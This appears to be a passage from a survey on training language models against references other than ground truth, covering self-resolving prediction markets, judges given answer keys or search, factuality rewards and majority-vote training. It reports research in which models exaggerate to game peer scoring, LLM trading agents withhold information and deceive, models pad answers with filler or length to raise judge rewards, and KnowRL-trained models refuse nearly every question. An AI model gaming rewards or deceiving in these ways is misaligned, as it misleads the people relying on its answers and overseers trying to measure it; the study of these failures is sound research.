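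Even if the reference adjusts only slightly toward the model's report, the model scores best by exaggerating a little, provided it can report any number and the reference takes the report at face value. For a slight exaggeration, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the model's true estimate, while the benefit grows in proportion to the distance. If the report has a fixed 10% of the weight, a model whose true estimate is 0.80 scores best by reporting about 0.82.

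Srinivasan and colleagues address this by assuming that each forecaster's evidence has a limited number of possible values, so a believable lie has to be large. By their formula for the market described below, again with δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, honesty is strictly best with 26 later reports if any two values differ by a factor of at least 2.7 in how strongly they favor "yes" over "no". If two values may differ by only 10%, it takes 47 reports. Without a minimum gap, they can still guarantee that lying gains no more than a small chosen amount. This weaker guarantee is more realistic for a language model, which can usually state any percentage.

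### What independence contributes

The bound shrinks with each added piece only if the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know the true answer, one piece doesn't help you predict another. If twenty pieces largely repeat each other, the first row of the table is a better guide than the last.

Independence also lets a probability alone convey everything a forecaster has learned about the question. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by a separate factor, so a reader who knows the odds before and after a report can work out that factor and combine it with the others. Without independence, the probabilities may convey none of this evidence. Suppose two forecasters are asked whether two tossed coins landed the same way up, and each has seen a different coin. Both honestly report 0.5, so their reports give a reference no information about the answer, even though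 their observations together determine it.

### A market that supplies its own reference

A self-resolving prediction market builds a reference from many pieces of evidence. Forecasters arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reports, and report a probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last report becomes the reference r. Its advantage comes from drawing on all the earlier reports, so the last forecaster need not be more capable than the others.

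Each forecaster's payment depends on how much the report improved on the one before. Someone who moves the market's probability from a to b receives

r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

A forecaster who raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.19 if the last report is 0.9 and loses 0.20 if it is 0.5. The final k forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because fewer than k reports follow theirs and the reference might not reflect enough evidence to outweigh an exaggeration.

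Because the market closes at random, nobody can tell in advance who will be last. The organizer sets the closing probability at 1/(T + k) to score T forecasters on average. With k = 25 and T = 75, the market has a 1% chance of closing after each report, and each forecaster has a 22% chance of receiving the flat fee.

The total of the scored payments is also limited, however many people take part. When the market moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.8, the two payments add up to what one forecaster would have received for moving it straight from 0.5 to 0.8. In a market that starts at 0.5, the total therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

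Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this market, meaning that no forecaster can expect to gain by lying if the others report honestly and everyone draws the right conclusions from what they see. This guarantee is weaker than that of a proper scoring rule applied to the real outcome, under which honesty is best whatever anyone else does. In this market, an honest forecaster may do badly if later forecasters lie.

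There are other equilibria. If everyone expects everyone else to answer 0.7 regardless of the evidence, each does best by also answering 0.7. Rewarding simple agreement would give such a group high rewards. In the market, a report that repeats the previous one scores zero because it adds no improvement. The first forecaster is the exception, because their report moves the market from its starting point to 0.7.

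It matters that every forecaster is scored against the same reference, the last report. Scoring each forecaster against the report k places later would pay people sooner, but when k is even, a group could alternate between reports of 0 and 1. Each report would then contradict the one before it and match its reference perfectly, which earns an infinite payment under the logarithmic rule.

### The manipulation objection

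In 2008, the blogger and investor Peter McCluskey criticized a simpler proposal from the book *Predictocracy*, which was to pay traders according to the market's own price at a later time. A manipulator could push the price in any direction, and other traders would have no reliable reward for pushing it back because no real outcome would ever settle the bets.

McCluskey (2024), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, considers the newer design an important improvement but still has concerns. If M of a market's N traders push the probability the same way, there is an M/N chance that one of them makes the last report and distorts everyone's payment. He also thinks it is less safe to assume that traders are truthful when the last report is certain to settle the market than when there is even a very small chance that the truth will be revealed.

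The payment rule partly addresses the original complaint. A manipulator who moves the market from 0.7 to 0.3 loses 0.34 if the last report is 0.7, and the next forecaster earns that much by moving it back. Manipulation is therefore expensive as long as the last report is honest. The organizer can make that more likely by averaging several late reports or by putting k trusted forecasters at the end. A developer training a language model has a further advantage, since the reference can be a separate model that receives no reward.

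However, the M/N figure leaves out how manipulators who report early mislead the honest forecasters who report later and treat each earlier report as evidence. Independent evidence gradually outweighs one false report, but it has to outweigh all M of them.

McCluskey thinks the design is useful only where later traders will be better informed. His example is a market in the spring of 2020 on whether social media sites should suppress the claim that COVID came from a laboratory. Evidence and analysis have improved since then without settling the matter, so traders in 2020 would have had a reason to anticipate today's probability. He expects such markets to be pointless for questions on which nobody expects to learn anything, such as how many angels fit on the head of a pin.

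### Experiments with people

The largest test of scoring people against other forecasters used a related method in which the reference does not read the answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,479 people online, of whom 1,284 remained after exclusions for reasons such as failed attention checks. In early June 2021, each participant forecast the June 30 answers to ten questions on topics such as COVID cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for being close to the real outcomes. Those in the second could win the same prize for being close to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. Those in the third could win $100 by lottery, regardless of their answers.

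The median error score, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the group scored on real outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored against the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two are statistically indistinguishable. When the researchers scored the whole range of outcomes that people considered possible, rather than only the middle estimate, the panel group did slightly worse than the real-outcomes group, at −0.51 compared with −0.61, and the lottery group scored −0.32.

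This is good evidence that people will try to be accurate when they are scored only against a better forecaster's answer. It is weaker evidence that people of equal skill would do the same when predicting one another's answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 such methods, notes that participants may have assumed that the panel's forecasts were close to the truth and much better than their own. The panel was probably more capable and better informed. Its members consulted more sources and spent a median of 135 minutes on the questions, compared with 44 for the people scored against them. Since the panel never saw the participants' answers, the experiment could not show whether people would try to sway it.

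In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect COVID deaths in the United States. Each forecaster's prize depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

Agreement of this kind does not establish accuracy. Nobody can observe what the untried policies would have done, but the forecasters also predicted the actual number of deaths, and both predictions were too low. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

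Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterward said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, differing by about 15% on average. Karger and colleagues had foreseen that forecasters might do this because they expect the other team to be biased, have evidence it lacks, or have a friend on it with whom to coordinate. Their example of private evidence is a hypothetical untranslated article that each opponent has a 10% chance of finding. The chance that everyone in a team of 50 misses it is only 0.5%. But one person's discovery hardly moves a median, so the remedy also depends on the finder convincing teammates.

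Experiments on self-resolving markets are smaller and use a simpler rule, paying out at the closing price. The usual worry is that such a market becomes what the economist John Maynard Keynes called a beauty contest, in which people guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders will answer the question at face value anyway, because the question is the only thing they can all be expected to have in mind. They found similar trading in ordinary and self-resolving markets, but their experiment had six participants, too few for statistical conclusions.

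Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving information markets* (2020) later reported a larger comparison. Participants traded on the share of black balls in an urn after seeing some draws from it, and the self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. Lehmann points out that very few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have realized that the two kinds of market paid out differently. He also describes a 2012 experiment with 78 people in which self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no self-resolving version beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

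People do game these methods when the opportunity is obvious. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann reviews, online workers repeatedly reported a simple signal and were paid based on other workers' reports. They soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, while workers on fixed pay were more honest. The game made coordination unusually easy, and honest reporting took no effort, which favored fixed pay. Still, no method in Lehmann's review fully resists collusion.

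### Where language models depart from the assumptions

No published work appears to have tested the self-resolving market with language models. Its proofs rest on three assumptions that these models are likely to violate.

All forecasters must have a common prior, meaning the same starting probabilities and the same view of how reliable each kind of evidence is. Otherwise the reference will misinterpret the report. Suppose a model starts from 0.5, and its evidence multiplies the odds by four, which gives 0.80. A reference that starts from 0.3 and gives the evidence equal weight arrives at 0.63, and a model that can predict this has an incentive not to report 0.80. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which trains language models on their agreement with one another, calls the common prior unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. Lehmann considers it reasonable only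 where people pass on a simple signal, as in labeling data.

Independence is doubtful for models trained on much the same text, and it is hard to verify in any open market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers using self-resolving markets to find which claims are relevant to a question, and points out that the last trader has great power. The required number of independent reports is also hard to guarantee when anyone may join, because one person could submit many of the reports from several accounts.

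The forecasters must also be separate agents that do not coordinate. Copies of one language model share their weights, so if a developer trains a single model to fill every position, each update reflects the rewards of all the copies. Giving no reward for repeating a forecast then offers little protection. If every copy answers 0.99 in a market that starts at 0.5, the first copy receives 0.64 and the others receive nothing. If honest copies all answer 0.80, their total reward is only 0.19. Training on the pooled reward would therefore favor answering 0.99, even if the copies never communicated.

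A language model's answer usually contains arguments as well as a number. In the theory, the answer sways the reference only as far as the claimed evidence would justify. But a judge that gives extra credit to fluent or confident writing can be swayed further, and independent evidence will correct this only if the judge weighs it properly.

In the closest experiment with language models, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents wrote private reasoning and public announcements as they traded in a prediction market. In 99% of the markets, they held back information on average, with announcements that were much shorter than the private reasoning and differed from it in meaning. Showing the agents the results of earlier experiments widened the gap in length and increased direct deception. Instructing them to maximize their payoff over all future rounds had no effect, and the researchers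 concluded that the agents could not plan ahead. A model trained with reinforcement learning would not need to plan ahead to learn to exaggerate, because training makes exaggeration more frequent whenever exaggerated answers happen to score well.

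## Judges given an answer key, search or other tools

A self-resolving market needs many independent reports to outweigh a false one. Language model developers usually take a simpler approach, giving a single judge material that the graded model did not have, such as the correct answer, the documents an answer should be based on, or a search engine. The judge still reads the answer it grades, so the answer can sway it, but the graded model cannot alter the key or the documents.

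### From prompt to reward

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) print their judge prompts in *No Free Labels*. The first contains the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded. It includes a statement that the reference is always correct, and instructions to compare the answer with the reference, identify mistakes and give a final verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" in a machine-readable format. In a second version, the judge picks the more correct of two answers. Krumdick and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdicts differed, because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first.

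The developer turns a verdict into a reward by giving one point for "correct" and zero for "incorrect". In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write this reward as R(q, g, r), where q is the question, g is the stored answer and r is the response. A reward model without an answer key computes R(q, r), so it has to rely on its own knowledge.

VerifyBench tests how well such functions work. It has 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people checked every label. A fixed program that compares mathematical expressions gave the right verdict on 67% of the responses. When the stored answer was a word or phrase, its accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was right 93% of the time overall, which is why many developers pay for a language model to do the comparison.

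### Information can matter more than the choice of judge

Yan and colleagues also removed the stored answers from the prompt, and the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1% with the answers, slightly more than the 80.2% that Qwen3-235B scored without them, so an answer key made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size. A judge still needs enough ability to use the key: Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the comparison, scored about 44% with or without it.

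Krumdick and colleagues studied which questions a judge gets wrong. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 160 business and finance questions and 40 math and reasoning questions. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each response. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

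When GPT-4o chose between two answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on those it could not. With a reference written by a person, the figures were 0.86 and 0.80. Its overall kappa with its own references was 0.64, which makes it look more reliable than it was on the questions it could not answer, where developers most need a grader.

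A weak judge with good references can also beat a stronger judge without them. When grading single answers, Qwen2.5-7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o had 0.52 with its own references. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o did better, with a kappa of 0.64 compared with 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B.

More recently, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) compared the effect of an answer key with that of other information in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way, and computed the answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems answered every question, and three judges graded the answers with the key, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with neither.

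| Judge | Kappa with the answer key | Kappa with retrieved material | Kappa with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

With the key, even the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the computed answers more closely than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. The retrieved material barely helped Claude, because eight passages are not enough to confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. Claude's near-perfect score of 0.98 shows that it applied the key correctly, but not that the key is right, since the same key defined the correct verdicts.

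Judging without the key also produced misleading rankings. Qwen3-14B gave first place to the system that answered from memory, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct. With the retrieved material, Claude judged 20.8% of all answers correct, close to the true figure of 20.4%. But it had rejected 33% of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones, and the two kinds of error canceled out in the total. They would not cancel in reinforcement learning, where each answer receives its own reward.

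One of the six systems could query the database. Han and colleagues found that Claude accepted 47% of this system's wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer. When Claude also saw the queries and their results, it accepted 26%, because it could spot some of the mistakes, such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

The source document is more useful when the question is whether an answer agrees with it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed what the judge saw. In one of their examples, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when it saw only this reply. When it was also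 given the passages, it pointed out that one contains a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims from existing collections, using balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Supplying the documents improved scores far more than using the most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Kumar and colleagues warn that this comparison covers a narrow range of judges and does not set an upper limit on how well a better judge could do from its own knowledge.

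Irrelevant material can make a judge worse. Giving the judge a source from another question raised false accusations from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for the true source. With only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the whole source, though it made slightly more false accusations.

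Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can be worse than no feedback. In another experiment, two models revised their responses to instructions whose requirements a program could check. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. That share fell to 70% after feedback from a judge that saw only the response, but rose to 87% when the models were told to revise without feedback and to 90% when they received an exact list of the failures. A deployed judge would normally see the user's request, but hiding only the specific requirements from the judge lowered the share nearly as much.

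### Wrong keys and judges that overrule them

Answer keys often come from language models and contain mistakes. In the math and reasoning part of MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3.

They then measured how different references affected grading on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. With an unrelated reference, taken from another question, it was 0.50, no worse than with none. With GPT-4o's own answers as references, once people had confirmed them, it was 0.61, which is not significantly below the result with human references. A developer can therefore have a model write the answer key, as long as someone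 checks it.

A judge sometimes detects an error in the answer key. One false reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, two American savings products. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct answer despite its instructions. Overruling the key gave the right result here, but doing so makes a judge unreliable when its own information is wrong or out of date.

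Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often judges depart from the reference they are given. They replaced reference answers with false ones and wrote responses matching either the original or the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept any response that matches the reference it is given. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o gave the verdict that the reference required 98.5% of the time with the original answers and 49.8% with random replacements of the same type. It mostly failed by rejecting responses that matched the replacement. The rate for GPT-5, a later model, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

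The judge's own beliefs seem to cause the drop, which almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 49 percentage points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

Since the replacements were false, a judge that overruled them disobeyed its instructions but had the facts right. Whether this is a fault in practice depends on whether the key or the judge is more often correct when they disagree. If the key has been carefully checked, it is probably correct more often. The worrying case is a fact that has changed since the judge was trained. Lee and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring here, because the drop was smallest on questions about fast-changing facts, where judges probably hold weaker beliefs.

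A judge that overrules its answer key also changes what the graded model learns. If the key's answer is surprising but true, and the judge grades by a common misconception instead, it rewards answers that repeat the misconception. A graded model trained on text similar to the judge's is likely to have the same misconception already, so training would reinforce it.

### Grading correctness and grading resemblance

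A correct key can also mislead a judge when a question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for factual errors in summaries of news articles. The judge saw the article, a good summary written by a person, both or neither.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The human summary | 0.552 | 85% |
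| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the human summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the article had improved its precision, the share of flagged sentences that were actually wrong. Adding the human summary undid 82% of that improvement, probably because two accurate summaries can include different facts. The judge treated a true sentence as unsupported because the human summary had left it out, even when the article confirmed it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two short summaries because that was easier than searching the long article.

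The reference helped on questions with a single correct answer. A judge given the answer scored 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge given a supporting passage and 0.645 for one given neither. The two results come from only one dataset each, but both are consistent with the judge grading resemblance to the reference. When only one answer is acceptable, an answer that matches the reference is correct, so grading resemblance also grades correctness. When many answers are acceptable, rewarding resemblance trains a model to include what the reference's author would have included, and the model loses reward for adding something true that the reference lacks.

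Even when a question has a single correct answer, a judge can reject a response that writes it differently. Yan and colleagues found that judges rejected correct lists because the values came in a different order, and correct formulas because the model had not simplified them. GPT-4o's accuracy was 90% on mathematical expressions overall but 78% on equations. In the solar cell experiment, Qwen3-14B rejected 17% of correct answers even though it had the key and a rule for how much error to allow, while Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 2%.

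Measures that only check similarity to a reference do even worse. Krumdick and colleagues chose whichever of two answers was more similar to the human reference. Counting shared words and phrases gave a kappa of at most 0.26, and the best method that compared numerical representations of meaning gave 0.38. Language-model judges given the same references scored between 0.50 and 0.87.

*VerifyBench* also has a harder set of 1,000 responses, on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best models were right on 87.9% of them, the fixed program on 76.0% and GPT-4o on 72.6%. These results show that a program's mistakes differ from a judge's, so developers could use one to check the other. The program's higher score doesn't make it a better judge than GPT-4o in general, because the researchers picked cases on which language models disagreed.

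The judge's mistakes affect training. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on math problems using several judges, and the judges that did well on *VerifyBench* produced larger gains. Some weaker judges left the model worse than before.

A model can also learn to exploit length. *How2Everything* (2026) describes training models to write step-by-step instructions, with a judge's yes-or-no verdict as the main reward and a second reward for staying close to the reference's average length of 97 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Without the length reward, Qwen3-8B's answers grew from 97 to 149 tokens, and its score rose from 49 to 67. Some of the added text may have been useful, but the paper attributes the rise to verbosity and keeps the length reward.

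### Checking an answer claim by claim

An answer key can't cover everything a model might write in a biography or a long explanation, so a search-based judge looks for evidence about the claims in the answer. VeriScore, the method from the opening section, checks each claim separately. For example, it splits "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" into one claim about her birthplace and another about her prizes. A language model labels each claim supported or unsupported, and a formula combines the labels into a score for the whole answer.

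SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) made this procedure widely known. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, SAFE used GPT-3.5 as the language model and Google as the search engine. It also rewrote vague references such as "he" and dropped claims that were irrelevant to the question. The later VeriScore skips the relevance check because that check removed too many claims worth checking. Newer verifiers are mainly designed to search less often. The one in *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, decides when to search, and reuses passages already found.

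The simplest score is precision, the share of claims that are supported. A single safe claim gets a perfect score, so SAFE combined precision with a measure of how much the answer covers. If S claims out of T are supported and K is the number of facts a reader would want, then

precision = S/T, recall = min(1, S/K),

and the score, called F1@K, is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With K = 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75. Four claims that are all supported score 0.33, and 20 supported claims out of 40 score 0.67. The choice of K sets the exchange rate between accuracy and detail, and nobody can determine it from the facts alone. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that reasonable choices changed the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1.

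The labels also depend on where the judge searches for evidence. *FactAlign* (2024), an early attempt to train a model on scores of this kind, searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money and reports very little effect on the results. But when Amatya and colleagues restricted the evidence further, checking each biography against only its subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed.

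A claim usually counts as unsupported whether the evidence contradicts it or the search finds nothing. To see how much this matters for VeriScore, two of its researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims were true. A model trained on such labels loses reward for correct but obscure facts, which may be the hardest for a reader to find elsewhere.

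### Using search results as a reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose early experiment produced the uninformative answer about Leon Wildes, combined three terms in their reward:

r = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ.

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail, at a decreasing rate. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights.

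The first term alone already determines when it pays to add a claim. Suppose the model gives a new claim a probability p of being labeled supported. Adding it changes the expected value of the term from S/(T + 1) to (S + p)/(T + 2), which is an increase whenever

p > S/(T + 1).

Adding a claim raises the score on average only if the claim's chance of passing is higher than the answer's current score. With 9 supported claims out of 19, the current score is 0.45, so adding a claim with a 50% chance raises it. With 18 out of 19, the score is 0.90, and even a claim with an 80% chance lowers it. The reward for detail makes adding claims more attractive in both cases. The formula doesn't reward the model for stating how sure it is of the claim it adds.

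The first two terms also reward true statements that don't answer the question. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of the biographies from a model they trained with this reward, and biographies with more filler received higher rewards. Other models that wrote long answers produced filler at least as often, so the reward may not have caused the filler, though it failed to discourage it.

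A reward that counts only errors tends to make answers shorter. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model became much shorter within a few training steps, because writing less was the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They stored up to ten web pages for each training question. During training, a program selected relevant passages from these pages, and Qwen3-32B, the judge, compared them with the whole answer. The answer received one point if the judge found no contradiction and zero otherwise. An answer with one contradicted claim therefore scored the same as an answer with ten, and claims that the passages did not mention had no effect on the score, whether they were true or false.

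They compared this reward with others on Qwen3-8B:

| Reward used in training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Chat score on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Claim-by-claim score from VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| One point if no contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

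A judge that rated general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Both search-based rewards greatly reduced errors, but the claim-by-claim score also made the model worse at ordinary chat, as judged by another language model. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to answers that drifted into irrelevant facts or vague statements that were trivially true.

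The simpler reward shortened answers without removing much that was correct. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This result depended on a training penalty for drifting from the original model. When that penalty was too weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers with few errors.

Amatya and colleagues had less encouraging results. They tried five methods for making models more factual, including the three-term reward, and could not fully reproduce the results of any. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method, they found no substantial improvement over the untrained model. One method had the highest precision on biographies because it had reduced most answers to a single word or sentence. Their training was shorter than in the original papers, only a tenth as long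 for the three-term reward, so longer training might have worked. They did not test the contradiction-based reward.

### What a reward pays for "I don't know"

Whether a model admits ignorance depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers. If a correct answer earns c, a wrong one w and an abstention a, a model with probability p of being right expects pc + (1 − p)w from answering. Answering pays more than abstaining when

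p > (a − w)/(c − w).

The table applies this to four rewards. KnowRL is one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce. The third row uses only the first term of the claim-by-claim reward and assumes the answer makes one claim.

| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0% |
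| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | above 67% |
| Claim-by-claim, S/(T + 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | above 0% |
| One point if no contradiction | 1 | 1 | 0 | never higher than abstaining |

None of these rewards requires the model to state a probability. Under KnowRL's payoffs, a model that is 70% sure and one that is 99% sure both do best by giving the same plain answer, so the model's behavior shows only whether its confidence is above the threshold.

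The threshold applies to the chance that the judge accepts the answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. With the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, KnowRL's payoffs make answering worthwhile once the chance of being right exceeds 61%. A more lenient judge lowers this percentage further and trains the model to guess more.

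Qwen3-8B still answered many questions after training with the contradiction-based reward, even though "I don't know" earns a full point without risk. On PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure people and things, it abstained 55% of the time when its instructions allowed it to. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When required to guess, the model was right as often as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

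Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the result to the penalty for drifting from the original model, which favors keeping answers the model would have given anyway. But at the strength they used for Qwen3-8B, the penalty can't fully explain it. Suppose the original model abstains on a question 1% of the time and is 90% likely to be right when it answers. Always abstaining would raise the expected reward by about 0.1, while the drift penalty would be only 0.001 × ln 100, or about 0.005. With enough training, the model should stop answering even this question. The researchers ended training early if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which may have mattered as much as the penalty.

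KnowRL's training can produce a model that refuses almost every question, even though its rewards favor answering when the chance of being correct is above 67%. Amatya and colleagues saw this whenever they used the published learning rate or left out the initial fine-tuning on examples. This may happen because a model that gets most training questions wrong receives more reward for refusing all of them than for answering all of them. It may then settle on refusing before it learns to tell the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

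A reward that gives no credit for abstaining should have the opposite effect. In the same comparison, the untrained model declined 81% of questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. After training with the claim-by-claim reward, it declined 41%. Correct answers rose from 3% to 5% of all questions, and wrong answers from 15% to 53%. The initial fine-tuning on examples may explain much of this change, since the reward stage barely changed accuracy on short questions.

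Some published scores hide these changes by leaving out refusals. Amatya and colleagues measured KnowRL's released model on SimpleQA with the original method, which counts only the questions a model attempts. By that measure, the model improved from 2.0% to 5.7%, though it had declined most of the questions.

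## More compute as the source of the reference

A model often answers better with more computing time, because it can work through intermediate steps, make several attempts and compare them. Developers who have no answer key or search engine can use the slower answer as the reference for grading a quick one. Both come from the same model, or nearly the same one, so any advantage the reference has must come from the extra computation.

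### Training a fast model to predict slower judgments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification. A person faces a question that is too hard to answer directly, splits it into easier subquestions, passes these to copies of the model, and combines the replies. The person and the copies together form a slower system that can do more than either alone. The model then learns to predict this system's answer without splitting the question, a step usually called distillation. The improved model gives better replies to subquestions, so the slower system also improves and gives the model a better target to learn from. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for the version in which the model copies the slower system's answers.

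In one task from the 2018 experiments, a rule maps each of 64 numbers to another, and the model must work out where a number ends up after the rule has been applied up to 64 times. A question about 64 steps can be split into two questions about 32 steps. A model that can already answer the shorter questions can supply the answer to the longer one, and then learn to give it directly.

Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks of this kind, with a fixed program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of answers, while amplification required only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. The program always split questions correctly, so the method still relied on ground truth for the splitting. The experiments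 did not test whether people can split real questions, such as those about economic policy, equally well. Mistakes in the subanswers also add up. If a question needs eight subanswers and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all eight are right only 66% of the time.

### Checking only a random sample

It may be impractical to make a slow judgment for every question. Prediction-augmented evaluation is a proposal for making better use of a trusted human evaluator's time, and the same reasoning applies to a slow model. Suppose a careful reviewer has 400 hours to rate 100 research papers. The reviewer could spend four hours on each, or other people could predict the reviewer's rating of every paper and the reviewer could spend 40 hours on each of ten papers drawn at random. A proper scoring rule then scores the predictions for those ten against the reviewer's ratings, and the other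 90 papers keep their predicted ratings.

Choosing papers at random doesn't change predictors' incentive because it only multiplies the expected penalty by a constant. If each paper has a 10% chance of selection, a prediction's expected penalty is a tenth of what it would be if the reviewer rated every paper, so the same prediction minimizes both. Predictors must not find out in advance which papers the reviewer will rate, or they could save their effort for those.

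The chance of selection must also not depend on the prediction, unless the scoring corrects for it. Suppose the reviewer approves or rejects each paper, and checks half of the papers with a predicted chance of approval above 50% but only a tenth of the rest. A predictor who believes the chance of approval is 70% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105 for reporting 70%. Reporting 49% cuts this to 0.1 × 0.254 = 0.025, because the reviewer is less likely to check. Dividing each penalty by the paper's chance of selection removes this advantage by returning the expected penalties to 0.21 and 0.254. With this correction, reviewers can check the most doubtful predictions more often, as long as every paper has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

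Even with a fair draw, a predictor who knows that the reviewer favors long papers does best to favor them too.

### Majority votes as the reference

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a very simple slow procedure, which is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Each training step works as follows:

1. The current model writes 64 answers to a question.
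2. A program extracts the final result from each and finds the most frequent one.
3. Answers that match this result receive a reward of one, and the rest receive zero.
4. Training updates the model using 32 of the 64 answers.

The next vote comes from the updated model, so the reference changes throughout training.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A vote of 25 is right if at least 13 attempts are, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for this:

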